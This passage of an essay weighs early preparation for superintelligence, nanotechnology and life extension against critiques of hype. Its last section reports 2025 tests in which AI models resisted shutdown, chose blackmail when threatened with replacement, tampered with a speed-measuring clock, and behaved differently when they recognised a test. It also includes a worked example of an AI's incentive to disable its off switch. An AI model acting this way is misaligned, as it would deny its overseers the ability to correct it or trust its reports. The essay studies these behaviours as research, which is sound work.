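The public's figure of 39 per cent leaves out people who answered "don't know". Between 12 and 21 per cent did so, depending on the question, so the figure would be roughly 31 to 34 per cent of everyone asked. When the pollsters repeated the survey in September, the public's figure had risen from 39 to 44 per cent. Anthropic's economists also fed each person's answers into a model of the economy. The median American's answers implied growth of 5.4 per cent in 2030, about twice the usual rate, which suggests the public is not especially sceptical. The median for staff was 17.1 per cent.

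Anthropic's staff have experience with AI that most people lack. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Among people who use AI at work, 59 per cent of staff said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 per cent of the public. This experience is relevant, but it comes from a company full of programmers that has rebuilt its work around its own product, and a hospital or building site may change much more slowly.

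The survey can't show who is right, because 2030 has not arrived, and agreement among the staff is weak evidence. People who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to join an AI company, they talk to one another every day, and many of them will become richer if investors share their optimism. In Page's terms, they may resemble the like-minded experts in the table above. The 91 per cent figure is the share of people who answered yes, not the probability that they are right, and all of them could be wrong.

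Other evidence favours the staff on this question. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI, and the general public has underestimated it more than most. Three months after the survey, a mathematician used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A machine that can help with that is plausibly not far from a discovery that would win a Nobel Prize in physics or chemistry. If so, insiders know something about capabilities that the public does not. They could still be wrong about how those capabilities will affect society, which even the best AI forecasters have predicted poorly.

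Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in 2025 that there was a "night and day" difference between AI experts, who were optimistic, and the public, who were increasingly worried about losing human abilities and control. Late that year Anthropic commissioned a separate survey of 51,993 Americans. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*, only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, while 43 per cent trusted independent experts and more than 70 per cent wanted the government to play a role in regulating it. These Americans seem to accept expertise but object to leaving the decision to people who profit from it.

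### Superintelligence becomes a public question

For most of its history, the debate about superintelligence took place among a few hundred people. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The first condition concerns knowledge and the second legitimacy, and it was sensible to require both. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Signing a statement drafted by a small group is a limited form of participation, but these signatories plainly didn't share a single vision of the future.

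Legislators followed with three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, describes Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow.

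On 12 November 2026 several nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

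This is roughly what defenders of small groups would have predicted. A few people raised an alarm, others took it up, and elected politicians and courts are now considering the issue. As of 2026, fear of superintelligence is no longer confined to a transhumanist clique. The early warnings probably helped, since people who had studied the subject for years supplied many of the arguments.

But the order of events also supports the critics. Most of the public joined in after companies had built powerful systems and invested enormous sums in them, and some of those companies were founded by people from the communities that had worried first. By then a ban had become much harder to impose, as Collingridge would have expected. The lawsuit is also a small success for Carrico's archive of public problem-solving, because the plaintiffs are using a law that Californians passed to deal with dishonest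 businesses, without superintelligence in mind. The court has yet to decide whether that law will work against AI companies.

Under the bills, officials who answer to voters would decide what risks to allow, and specialists would test the models. This is close to the division of labour Bostrom had in mind, but without the secrecy that made his version frightening. The bills would still leave out most of the people with a stake, since about 96 per cent of them live outside the United States.

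## What talk of extreme futures does in the present

Carrico's charge is that projections do harm now, so it can be checked without waiting for superintelligence. He and later critics say that talk of extreme futures draws attention away from present harms, inflates promises and investment, makes one path look inevitable, and helps a few people gain power in the name of security. Any of these four claims could be true without the others. Critics often make these claims about promises and warnings alike, but a company that promises a miracle may have very different effects from a campaigner who warns of extinction.

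### How a promise becomes a requirement

In the 1990s Harro van Lente and Arie Rip explained how talk about a technology can change what people do before the technology exists. Their field is now called the sociology of expectations.

Suppose a chemist tells a funder that better membranes could one day provide cheap clean water. Other chemists repeat the promise because it helps them get grants too, and the funder adds clean water to its list of goals. Applicants then have to explain how their work will contribute to clean water, or lose out. The grants come with deadlines, and researchers who miss them make new promises to keep the programme going. All this can happen without anyone lying or even believing the promise. A company may join in only because it thinks its rivals believe it.

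Sometimes promises about a technology help to bring it about. In the 1990s American chip makers used shared roadmaps based on Moore's Law to tell their suppliers what equipment each new generation of chips would need and when. Suppliers who fell behind risked losing their customers, so the forecast helped to keep chips improving at the predicted rate.

Nanotechnology shows how much money a promise can attract. In January 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. He spoke of materials ten times as strong as steel, a device the size of a sugar cube that could hold the contents of the Library of Congress, and tests that could find a tumour only a few cells across. He said some of these goals might take twenty years or more. Federal spending on nanotechnology rose from about $270 million in 2000 to about $1.2 billion in 2005. Officials at the National Science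 Foundation forecast a trillion-dollar market by about 2015, and other governments started their own programmes.

Many chemists and materials scientists then began to call their existing work nanotechnology, because that was what the grants were for. Some of the money also went to people who studied the promises. *Responsibility through Anticipation?* (Urueña, 2022) describes how the National Science Foundation paid for a Center for Nanotechnology and Society at Arizona State University, partly to help nanotechnology funding go smoothly. Officials feared that the public would turn against the technology, a fear Rip called "nanophobia-phobia". The scholars who took the money saw a chance to find out whether the public could help steer a technology from the start.

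The spending had other causes besides the promises. Researchers had new microscopes that could move single atoms, and American officials worried about competition from Japan and Europe. Most of the money went to fairly ordinary research on materials and electronics, and very little to Drexler's machines, and taxpayers may well have got good value. The case supports the claim that promises attract money and change how researchers describe their work, but it doesn't show that the public would have been better off without the promises.

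### Investment in AI

AI has attracted far more money than nanotechnology. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, then the largest funding round for any private technology company. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises about AGI last unusually long because nobody can show that they have failed. Ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints its buyers. Promoters of "deep hype" promise to transform civilisation at some unspecified date, so they can always ask for more time. AGI also isn't meant for any particular use. If a new kind of insulin doesn't work, everybody can see that it has failed, but a company that promises a machine for everything can point to a different use.

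This account explains quite well how the promises persist, but its evidence is mostly OpenAI documents and statements by company leaders. These show what the companies promised but not why investors paid. Some of the promises can also be checked, since AI has already achieved several of the things that Utilitarian listed in 2007.

Warnings are a less likely cause of the investment than ChatGPT. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out that funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion. They think the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT caught the attention of both investors and people worried about AI. One of these philosophers works for the Future of Life Institute, but the explanation is still sensible.

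Gleiberman more specifically accuses people who claim to be making technology safe of paying others to build it. She cites grants from Open Philanthropy, the main funder of the effective altruist movement. In 2016 it gave nearly $3 million to a laboratory that maps brains, and in 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI. Between 2017 and 2023 it also made several grants, totalling more than $8 million, to support a researcher trying to reverse ageing. These grants show that, as she says, money from people worried about the future often went into building technology.

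One of her examples is much weaker. Open Philanthropy gave the roboticist Pieter Abbeel and a colleague about $1.1 million for AI safety in 2018, and Gleiberman notes that Abbeel also co-founded Covariant, a company whose robots replace warehouse workers. But Covariant started in 2017 under another name, so the grant can hardly have led to it. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was also small compared with Microsoft's 2023 partnership with the company, which at $10 billion was worth more than 300 times as much. Early money can matter more than its size suggests, though, and people worried about AI helped found AI laboratories, which is better evidence for her view than most of the grants.

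### Criti-hype

Critics of a technology can also exaggerate what it can do. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that depends on the hype it attacks and adds to it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) applies the idea to emotion AI, software that supposedly reads people's feelings from their faces or voices. If campaigners warn that the police will use it to read the mood of protesters, they imply that it works. That might win a ban on its use at protests but help its makers sell it to employers and detectives. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, until campaigners drew attention to the harm that emotion AI was actually doing. The final law bans most uses of it in workplaces and schools.

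Rip and Nordmann had complained that nanotechnology ethicists did much the same thing, according to Nanowerk's *Ethical discussions concerning nanotechnology are often too futuristic* (2009). Neil Selwyn, who studies technology in education, admits he is tempted to do it too. In Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he gives the example of headbands that monitor pupils' brain activity, which he enjoys denouncing even though hardly any schools use them. He thinks many education companies are mainly trying to attract investors, so critics who treat their ideas as a serious threat help advertise them. Vinsel advises researchers to start with people who are suffering, then look for the technologies involved. Julia Ticona did something like this when she recruited low-paid workers in phone shops and petrol stations. She found that they suffered less from a lack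 of technology than from having to rely on it in a system that profited from them.

The idea also applies to warnings about superintelligence. A researcher who says that an AI company might kill everyone also implies that the company may be about to build the most powerful machine in history, and an investor may care only about the second part. Vice titled its podcast with Vinsel *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*.

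But criticism is criti-hype only if the claims it repeats are inflated, as most claims about emotion AI are. Deciding whether claims about superintelligence are inflated requires examining what AI can do, which Carrico refused to discuss. Vinsel wrote in *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2023, that early stories about new technologies are almost always wrong and that business futurists have a terrible record. This was a reasonable starting point, but most forecasters turned out to be wrong because they expected too little of AI. Someone who had warned in 2023 that a mathematician would use AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 would have sounded like a promoter, but would have been right. Vinsel's scepticism has held up better for predictions about how AI would change society.

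### Whether warnings distract people

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them, notes that the question of extinction had by then reached the White House and Downing Street.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of AI catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant in the main groups saw five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI catastrophes, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers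 had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how headlines about catastrophe changed the ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction for multiple tests? |
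|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing a catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | yes |
| The same | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | yes |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | yes |
| The same | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | no |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | narrowly not |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | no |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | no |
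| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | no |

If warnings distracted people, their ratings of present harms should have fallen. Only one rating fell, in May, and it did not fall again in the larger June experiment. Judging by the p-value for the June result, the true change was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely. In June, participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

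This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, but reading five headlines once is very different from following the news for years. The participants were paid volunteers who answered straight away, and nobody knows how long the effects lasted. They could also rate every danger highly, whereas a minister with one free afternoon or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. In comments published by the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, written by a blogger who fears extinction from AI, goes too far in treating the experiments as having disproved the distraction claim.

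A later study suggests another reason why warnings of extinction may not distract the public much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in campaigning and policy, argue that talk of extinction has failed to mobilise people for long because most people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the end of humanity with their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise their concern more. The researchers did not set out to measure distraction, but like Hoes and Gilardi they found that present harms worry people most. If they are right, people who warn of extinction are less to blame for distracting the public than their critics think, but they also have little effect on it.

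*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay by James O'Sullivan published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, probably gives the fullest recent version of all four claims. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, contrasts imaginary machine gods with Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their movements, and with people in poor countries who look at images of child abuse all day so that AI can learn to filter them. He says political attention has focused on future systems, and cites President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, and the section of the EU's AI Act on risks from the most powerful models.

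The harms he describes are real, but his examples don't show that talk of superintelligence made governments neglect them. He is right that Biden's order made its strongest demands on the developers of very large models, but it also dealt with discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. The AI Act's heaviest fines, up to 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, are for banned practices such as social scoring and reading workers' emotions. The maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, including the most powerful ones, is 3 per cent. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks but signed several on deepfakes and other present problems, as Swoboda and colleagues point out.

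They also admit that some work on present harms, such as removing biased material from training data, might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so funding one can take money from the other. Nordmann and Rip found signs of this in nanotechnology ethics. For AI, nobody has shown that it happens on a large scale. Testing this would require comparing government and foundation budgets, or the time legislators spend on each subject, before and after the warnings became prominent.

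### Whether the talk makes one future look inevitable

Company leaders often say that AGI is coming whether people like it or not. O'Sullivan translates "we can't stop progress" as "you can't stop us". He argues that predictions of AGI within five to twenty years are especially useful to the companies, because the date is close enough to justify huge investment now and far enough away that nobody has to answer for it yet. Money and researchers then move from other kinds of AI to AGI, and the prediction starts to look correct. This is van Lente and Rip's mechanism on a large scale. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, similarly warns that hype can narrow the range of research, and blames researchers as well as companies.

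Gleiberman finds the same assumption among people who issue warnings. She quotes Nick Bostrom saying of superintelligence that, unless a cataclysm destroys humanity first, "it will happen", which leaves only the question of how to make it safe. Vernor Vinge reasoned similarly in 1993 when he dismissed laws against such machines. Gleiberman objects that a society could decide not to build them, and she is right that an argument for making a technology safe does not show that anyone has to build it.

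However, many of the same warnings have led people to demand that companies stop. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for laboratories to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that a pause was not enough and that governments should shut the work down. The 2025 statement against superintelligence called for a ban. People who thought AGI inevitable would have no reason to make these demands. The 2023 letter came almost eight weeks before Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to the US Senate about the dangers of AI, so his testimony did not prompt it. Belsunces Gonçalves mistakenly dates the letter to six days after the testimony.

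Critics are right about how company leaders talk, and probably right that this talk affects where researchers choose to work. Their case against the people who warn about the technology is much weaker, because those people disagree about whether anyone can stop it.

### Power in the name of security

The claim about power has better support. If people believe that whoever builds a weapon first will dominate the world, each side has a reason to hurry and to keep the public out of the decision. Gleiberman compares talk of AI risk to the "missile gap", the belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By 1961 American officials knew it was false, and Daniel Ellsberg, who advised them on nuclear war, later put the true figures at about forty American missiles to four Soviet ones. The United States still built a thousand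 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own force in turn.

AI companies now use a similar argument. In 2023 Altman told senators that a government agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told them that requiring approval before a company releases a model would be disastrous for America's lead, chiefly meaning its lead over China. O'Sullivan argues that such rivalry makes speed seem safe and caution seem reckless. He seems right, since each company or country can justify its haste by pointing to a less careful rival.

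But this argument relies more on fear of a rival than on fear of AI. On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which O'Sullivan describes as though it were still in force. The next day he announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Warnings about extinction were losing influence in Washington at the time, but the race continued.

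O'Sullivan's account of OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 also fits awkwardly with his view that such warnings are a source of power. The board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. O'Sullivan concludes that talk of saving humanity gives way whenever it conflicts with profit. If so, the companies' power comes mainly from their money, staff and computers, and the warnings add at most a little to it.

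Some critics of concentrated power use extreme projections themselves. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, complains that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed AI's political and economic dangers. He explores an unlikely but disastrous future in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy in very few hands and destroys democratic institutions. His warning about a technology that did not exist when he wrote is meant to make people resist concentrated power.

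Warnings have also given governments some control over the companies. While it was in force, Biden's order made developers of the largest models report their safety tests. Britain's taskforce became the AI Security Institute, which has tested leading models, some before release. In 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law than the bill he had vetoed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise safety concerns. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed the vetoed bill, which suggests that talk of catastrophe does not simply serve their interests. These rules are modest, and a licensing system could still favour big companies that can afford the paperwork. But the rules apply to existing systems, and officials can also use the disclosures to look for present harms.

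O'Sullivan wants the same two measures that people who warn of extinction have been asking for. Developers would have to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them, and international agreements would limit the most dangerous research.

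## What early preparation produced in nanotechnology, life extension and AI

The groups that prepared for nanotechnology, life extension and AI started long enough ago that we can check whether each technology came in the form they had pictured, whether their early work proved useful, and who shaped what happened. Nanotechnology best supports the critics of early preparation, while AI is the hardest case for them to explain.

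### The replicator that nobody needed

For a while, many people knew nothing about nanotechnology except the runaway replicator. Bill Joy warned of it in *Wired* in 2000, and Michael Crichton wrote his 2002 novel *Prey* about a swarm of nanobots. According to Physics World, remarks by the Prince of Wales then led to banner headlines about robots turning the planet into grey goo.

In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the grey goo scenario an "obsolete distraction". He and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, had just argued that a factory could make molecular products more simply without self-copying parts, and that nobody therefore had a reason to do the difficult engineering a runaway replicator would require. Drexler said he would still have described the risks in 1986, but would have used a duller name than "grey goo" and started talking sooner about a bulky desktop machine. By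 2004 he thought the chief danger was what people would choose to do with the technology in a competitive world.

He added that researchers had begun to discard small self-copying machines more than ten years earlier. That was well before the 1999 workshop where he and others began drafting the Foresight Institute's rules to guard against such machines.

Later versions of the rules partly caught up. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, wrote that manufacturing would never need autonomous replicators. He argued that a machine taken out of a molecular factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket, and that the main risk lay in the factory's products, such as large quantities of cheap and very strong conventional weapons. He kept the precautions against replicators because terrorists might build one on purpose, and cited a catalogue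 by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle of 137 design properties, each a possible point of control. Lewis (2009), in *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing*, suggested holding a conference like Asilomar once self-replicating nanotechnology is imminent, which it has not yet been.

Jacobstein also noted that people could inhale the nanoparticles companies were already selling, and that these might pass from the blood into the brain, but he thought it reasonable to assume that regulators would deal with them. Others gave these particles priority. Some experts at a workshop described in the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) wanted more research on the hazards of carbon nanotubes, while many participants thought self-copying robots were probably physically impossible. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004),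 written with the Royal Academy of Engineering, called for immediate research on how nanoparticles affect health and the environment.

The concern was justified. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues injected long carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and found the same kind of inflammation and lesions that asbestos causes. They knew what to look for because doctors had spent decades studying what asbestos fibres did to miners and shipyard workers. As Carrico said it would, the archive of knowledge from an old public struggle helped people assess a new material, and they did not need to imagine molecular factories to use it.

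### Drexler and Smalley

Whether Drexler's machines could work at all was a separate question. Drexler debated it in letters with the chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced the letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*.

Smalley had argued that no machine could build things one atom at a time with tiny fingers. The fingers would be made of atoms, so too few of them would fit around a reaction, and an atom would stick to the finger that held it. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in chosen positions, and the atoms within each molecule would be held in place by their bonds to neighbouring atoms.

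Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. He thought controlling the result would take something like an enzyme, which works only in water and so can't make steel or a crystal of silicon. He had seen no convincing argument that Drexler's method could reliably perform more than a "very, very short" list of reactions.

Smalley was wrong about enzymes, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some work in organic solvents. He also treated Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as an admission that none existed, which doesn't follow. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler in the dozen years since he set out his ideas rigorously. But the lack of such a case doesn't show that the machines would work, and Drexler was very confident for someone without experiments. He predicted that positioned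 molecules could react millions of times a second, as reliably as a computer switches.

Each man also thought the other was endangering the public. Drexler wrote that failing to develop the technology would amount to unilateral disarmament. Smalley told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had just read thirty essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-copying nanobots were possible.

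Drexler sensibly asked for an independent scientific review. The New Atlantis points out that members of Congress had praised the idea of building things atom by atom when they debated a nanotechnology bill in 2003, but Christine Peterson, Foresight's president, complained in Nanotechnology Now that "entrenched interests" had removed even a study of the idea from the bill. A National Academies committee did examine the idea in 2006. Its report, *A Matter of Size*, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates or speed of a system that builds this way, and recommended experiments.

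Researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, have since done mechanosynthesis experiments, described in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026). Working at 4 degrees above absolute zero, they stood tall molecules upright on one silicon surface, each holding a pair of carbon atoms at its tip, and prepared two reactive sites on a second silicon surface. With the voltage off, they brought the surfaces together, a little closer on each attempt, until the carbon pair bonded to the chosen sites and broke away from the molecule. They could then add another pair to the first, making a chain of four atoms. Freitas and Merkle were among the 47 authors, and Merkle had taken part in the 1999 workshop.

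*Mechanosynthesis*, a Biostasis newsletter article for people interested in preserving the dead at low temperatures for future revival, describes related experiments by the same company.

| Operation | Successes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a chosen hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | Biostasis |
| Remove a silicon atom, at 4 kelvins | 63 of 63 | Biostasis |
| Remove a silicon atom, at 77 kelvins | 100 of 100 | Biostasis |
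| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair to four atoms | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |

Drexler was right that machines can make and break chosen bonds on a dry surface, without an enzyme. Biostasis concludes that Smalley's objections were design problems rather than fundamental barriers. Its readers have a stake in that conclusion, but the figures support it.

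Smalley's list is still short, and reliability is far below what Drexler promised. Making two four-atom chains requires all four carbon steps to succeed, which has a probability of 0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84, or about 70 per cent. Without error correction, a sequence of 100 steps at 93 per cent each would succeed about once in 1,400 attempts, and a useful machine might need millions of steps.

Nanoscale science meanwhile developed in a different direction. The *NNI Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* puts the American government's request for the National Nanotechnology Initiative that year at $1.45 billion. Companies now make television screens with light-emitting nanocrystals, and the Pfizer and Moderna Covid vaccines used tiny fatty particles to carry genetic instructions into cells. Chemists, drug companies, chip makers and grant officials shaped these products, and the replicator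 rules had no visible influence on them.

Drexler's early work still inspired some good research. Smalley told Drexler that he had started in nanotechnology because he read *Engines of Creation* in 1991. In 1981 Drexler had proposed protein design as the first step towards molecular machines. It became an important science, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. But the attempt to make molecular machines safe in advance produced almost nothing that anyone has used.

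### Life extension and its reviewers

By 2005 Aubrey de Grey had divided the damage of ageing into seven kinds: lost cells, cells that refuse to die, cancerous mutations, mutations in the mitochondria that supply cells with energy, waste inside cells, waste between cells, and links that stiffen the tissue. He proposed a treatment for each, and his list gave other scientists much more to examine.

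Twenty-eight researchers on ageing attacked the plan that year in the journal *EMBO Reports*. In *Science fact and the SENS agenda*, Warner, Anderson, Austad and colleagues pointed out that none of de Grey's proposed treatments had been shown to lengthen the life of any organism, and wrote that the programme "commands no respect at all within the informed scientific community". De Grey replied that researchers who study how ageing works are not necessarily the best judges of how to repair it. He had a point, since engineers can sometimes fix a system they don't fully understand, but he still needed evidence that the repairs would work.

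The magazine *Technology Review* then offered $20,000, half of it from de Grey's own foundation, to any molecular biologist who could show that the plan was so wrong that it was "unworthy of learned debate". The five judges included the geneticist Craig Venter and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In July 2006 they announced that nobody had succeeded, although Preston Estep and colleagues received $10,000 for the best attempt. One judge, Nathan Myhrvold, considered the plan an untested idea that some people might find intriguing and others were free to doubt.

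This verdict gave de Grey's ideas very little support, because an idea can be worth debating and still be wrong. His supporters sometimes treat it as a victory anyway. But later work on cells that resist dying shows that the judges were right not to close the question. In 2016 a team at the Mayo Clinic reported that clearing many of these cells from normal mice lengthened their median life by roughly a quarter. The benefit has been harder to obtain in people. In 2020 a drug that Unity Biotechnology designed to clear such cells from arthritic knees did no better than a placebo.

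The drug rapamycin was another early success, but it went against de Grey's advice to leave metabolism alone, because it changes how cells respond to nutrients. In 2009 three American laboratories reported that starting mice on it at 20 months, roughly equivalent to 60 human years, extended their remaining life by 28 per cent in males and 38 per cent in females. De Grey had hoped to treble the remaining life of middle-aged mice, an increase of 200 per cent.

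Nobody has come close to that, but de Grey's foundation never had nearly as much money as his forecast assumed, so the failure doesn't strictly refute him. The field later received large sums, mostly for other approaches. Altos Labs started in 2022 with $3 billion to study reprogramming, which resets some features of old cells to a younger state. The technique grew out of Shinya Yamanaka's discovery in 2006 that four genes can turn an ordinary cell back into a stem cell. De Grey could not have put that discovery on his 2002 list, and it is the kind of surprise Popper had in mind. Early in 2026 American regulators allowed Life Biosciences to begin testing partial reprogramming in people with optic nerve diseases.

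In 2023 de Grey's new organisation, the LEV Foundation, began testing a combination of four treatments in 1,000 middle-aged mice. It hoped to add at least a year to their average lifespan, but the first trial fell well short. As of 2026 no treatment has been shown to slow ageing as a whole in people, and nobody has lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122.

De Grey's organisations paid for some useful work. In 2015, chemists at Yale used money from his foundation to make glucosepane, one of the cross-links that stiffen old tissue, so that others could look for ways to break it. The social preparation he called for has had no such use. If governments had set resources aside as he wanted, the money would have gone unused for two decades.

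Carrico's critique therefore fits de Grey's social plans much better than his laboratory plans. Researchers could test the repairs one by one and keep those that worked, without first agreeing whether anyone would live to 1,000. Public institutes, universities and rich investors did most to shape the field, and many of them wanted to treat particular diseases.

### What abstract theory predicted about AI

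People who worked on advanced AI before 2015 had even less to test than de Grey, but they made some good predictions. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable system with almost any goal would tend to protect itself, gather resources, guard its goal against changes and try to improve itself. His first example was a chess-playing robot, which would have a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody had programmed it to fear this, because it could win no more games once it was off.

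An AI system can have a reason to disable its off switch with almost any goal, whether that is playing chess or curing cancer. Suppose a system's only goal is to finish a task, and it has a 0.9 chance of finishing if left alone. If there is a 0.1 chance that somebody switches it off first, its chance of finishing falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Disabling the switch would raise that chance again, so the system has a reason to do it unless the attempt itself would lower that chance by more than 0.09.

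Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) and added that a system may follow its instructions literally in a way nobody wanted. For example, a machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. A machine might also behave well while it was weak, because it expected its makers to correct it if it misbehaved, and stop behaving well once they could no longer correct it.

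Researchers tested several of these ideas on real systems in 2025. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it finished. Anthropic placed models in a fictional company, where they read that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. METR checked whether models cheated on programming and AI research tasks.

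| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A system will resist shutdown | Palisade, with no instruction about shutdown | o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs |
| The same | Palisade, with an instruction to allow it | o3 interfered in 7 of 100 runs |
| A system will protect itself at others' expense | Anthropic, with replacement threatened | Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose blackmail in 96 per cent of runs |
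| A system will game its objective | METR, AI research tasks | o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs |
| The same | METR, a broader set of software tasks | o3 cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs |

One of METR's tasks was to make a program run faster. Instead of improving the program, o3 sometimes tampered with the clock that measured its speed. When METR asked the model whether this was what the user wanted, it answered no all ten times.

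The results fit the theory surprisingly well, but they are weaker evidence than the highest percentages suggest. Anthropic had built its scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way for the model to save itself, and knew of no such case in ordinary use. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 55 per cent of the time when it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5 per cent when it wrote that it was in a test, which is worrying for anyone who relies on tests. The human writing used to train such a system also includes many stories about machines that fight for their lives, so the model may be continuing a familiar plot instead of calculating how to finish its task.

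Developers can reduce such behavior. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception, and its rate of covert actions across a range of tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. Part of the fall may have come from the model detecting more often that it was being tested. The problem persists in newer systems. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI's system card for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reported fewer improper actions in simulated office work but more signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated.

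Carrico's side could answer that practical people would have found all this anyway. Teachers have long known that schools judged by test scores teach to the test, and programmers were collecting examples of software that gamed its objective well before 2014. This objection is fair for the prediction about gaming but less convincing for resistance to shutdown, because no earlier software had shown it and few engineers would have thought to look. The theory made a real contribution there, because researchers learned from it which experiments to run.

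### What the theory missed

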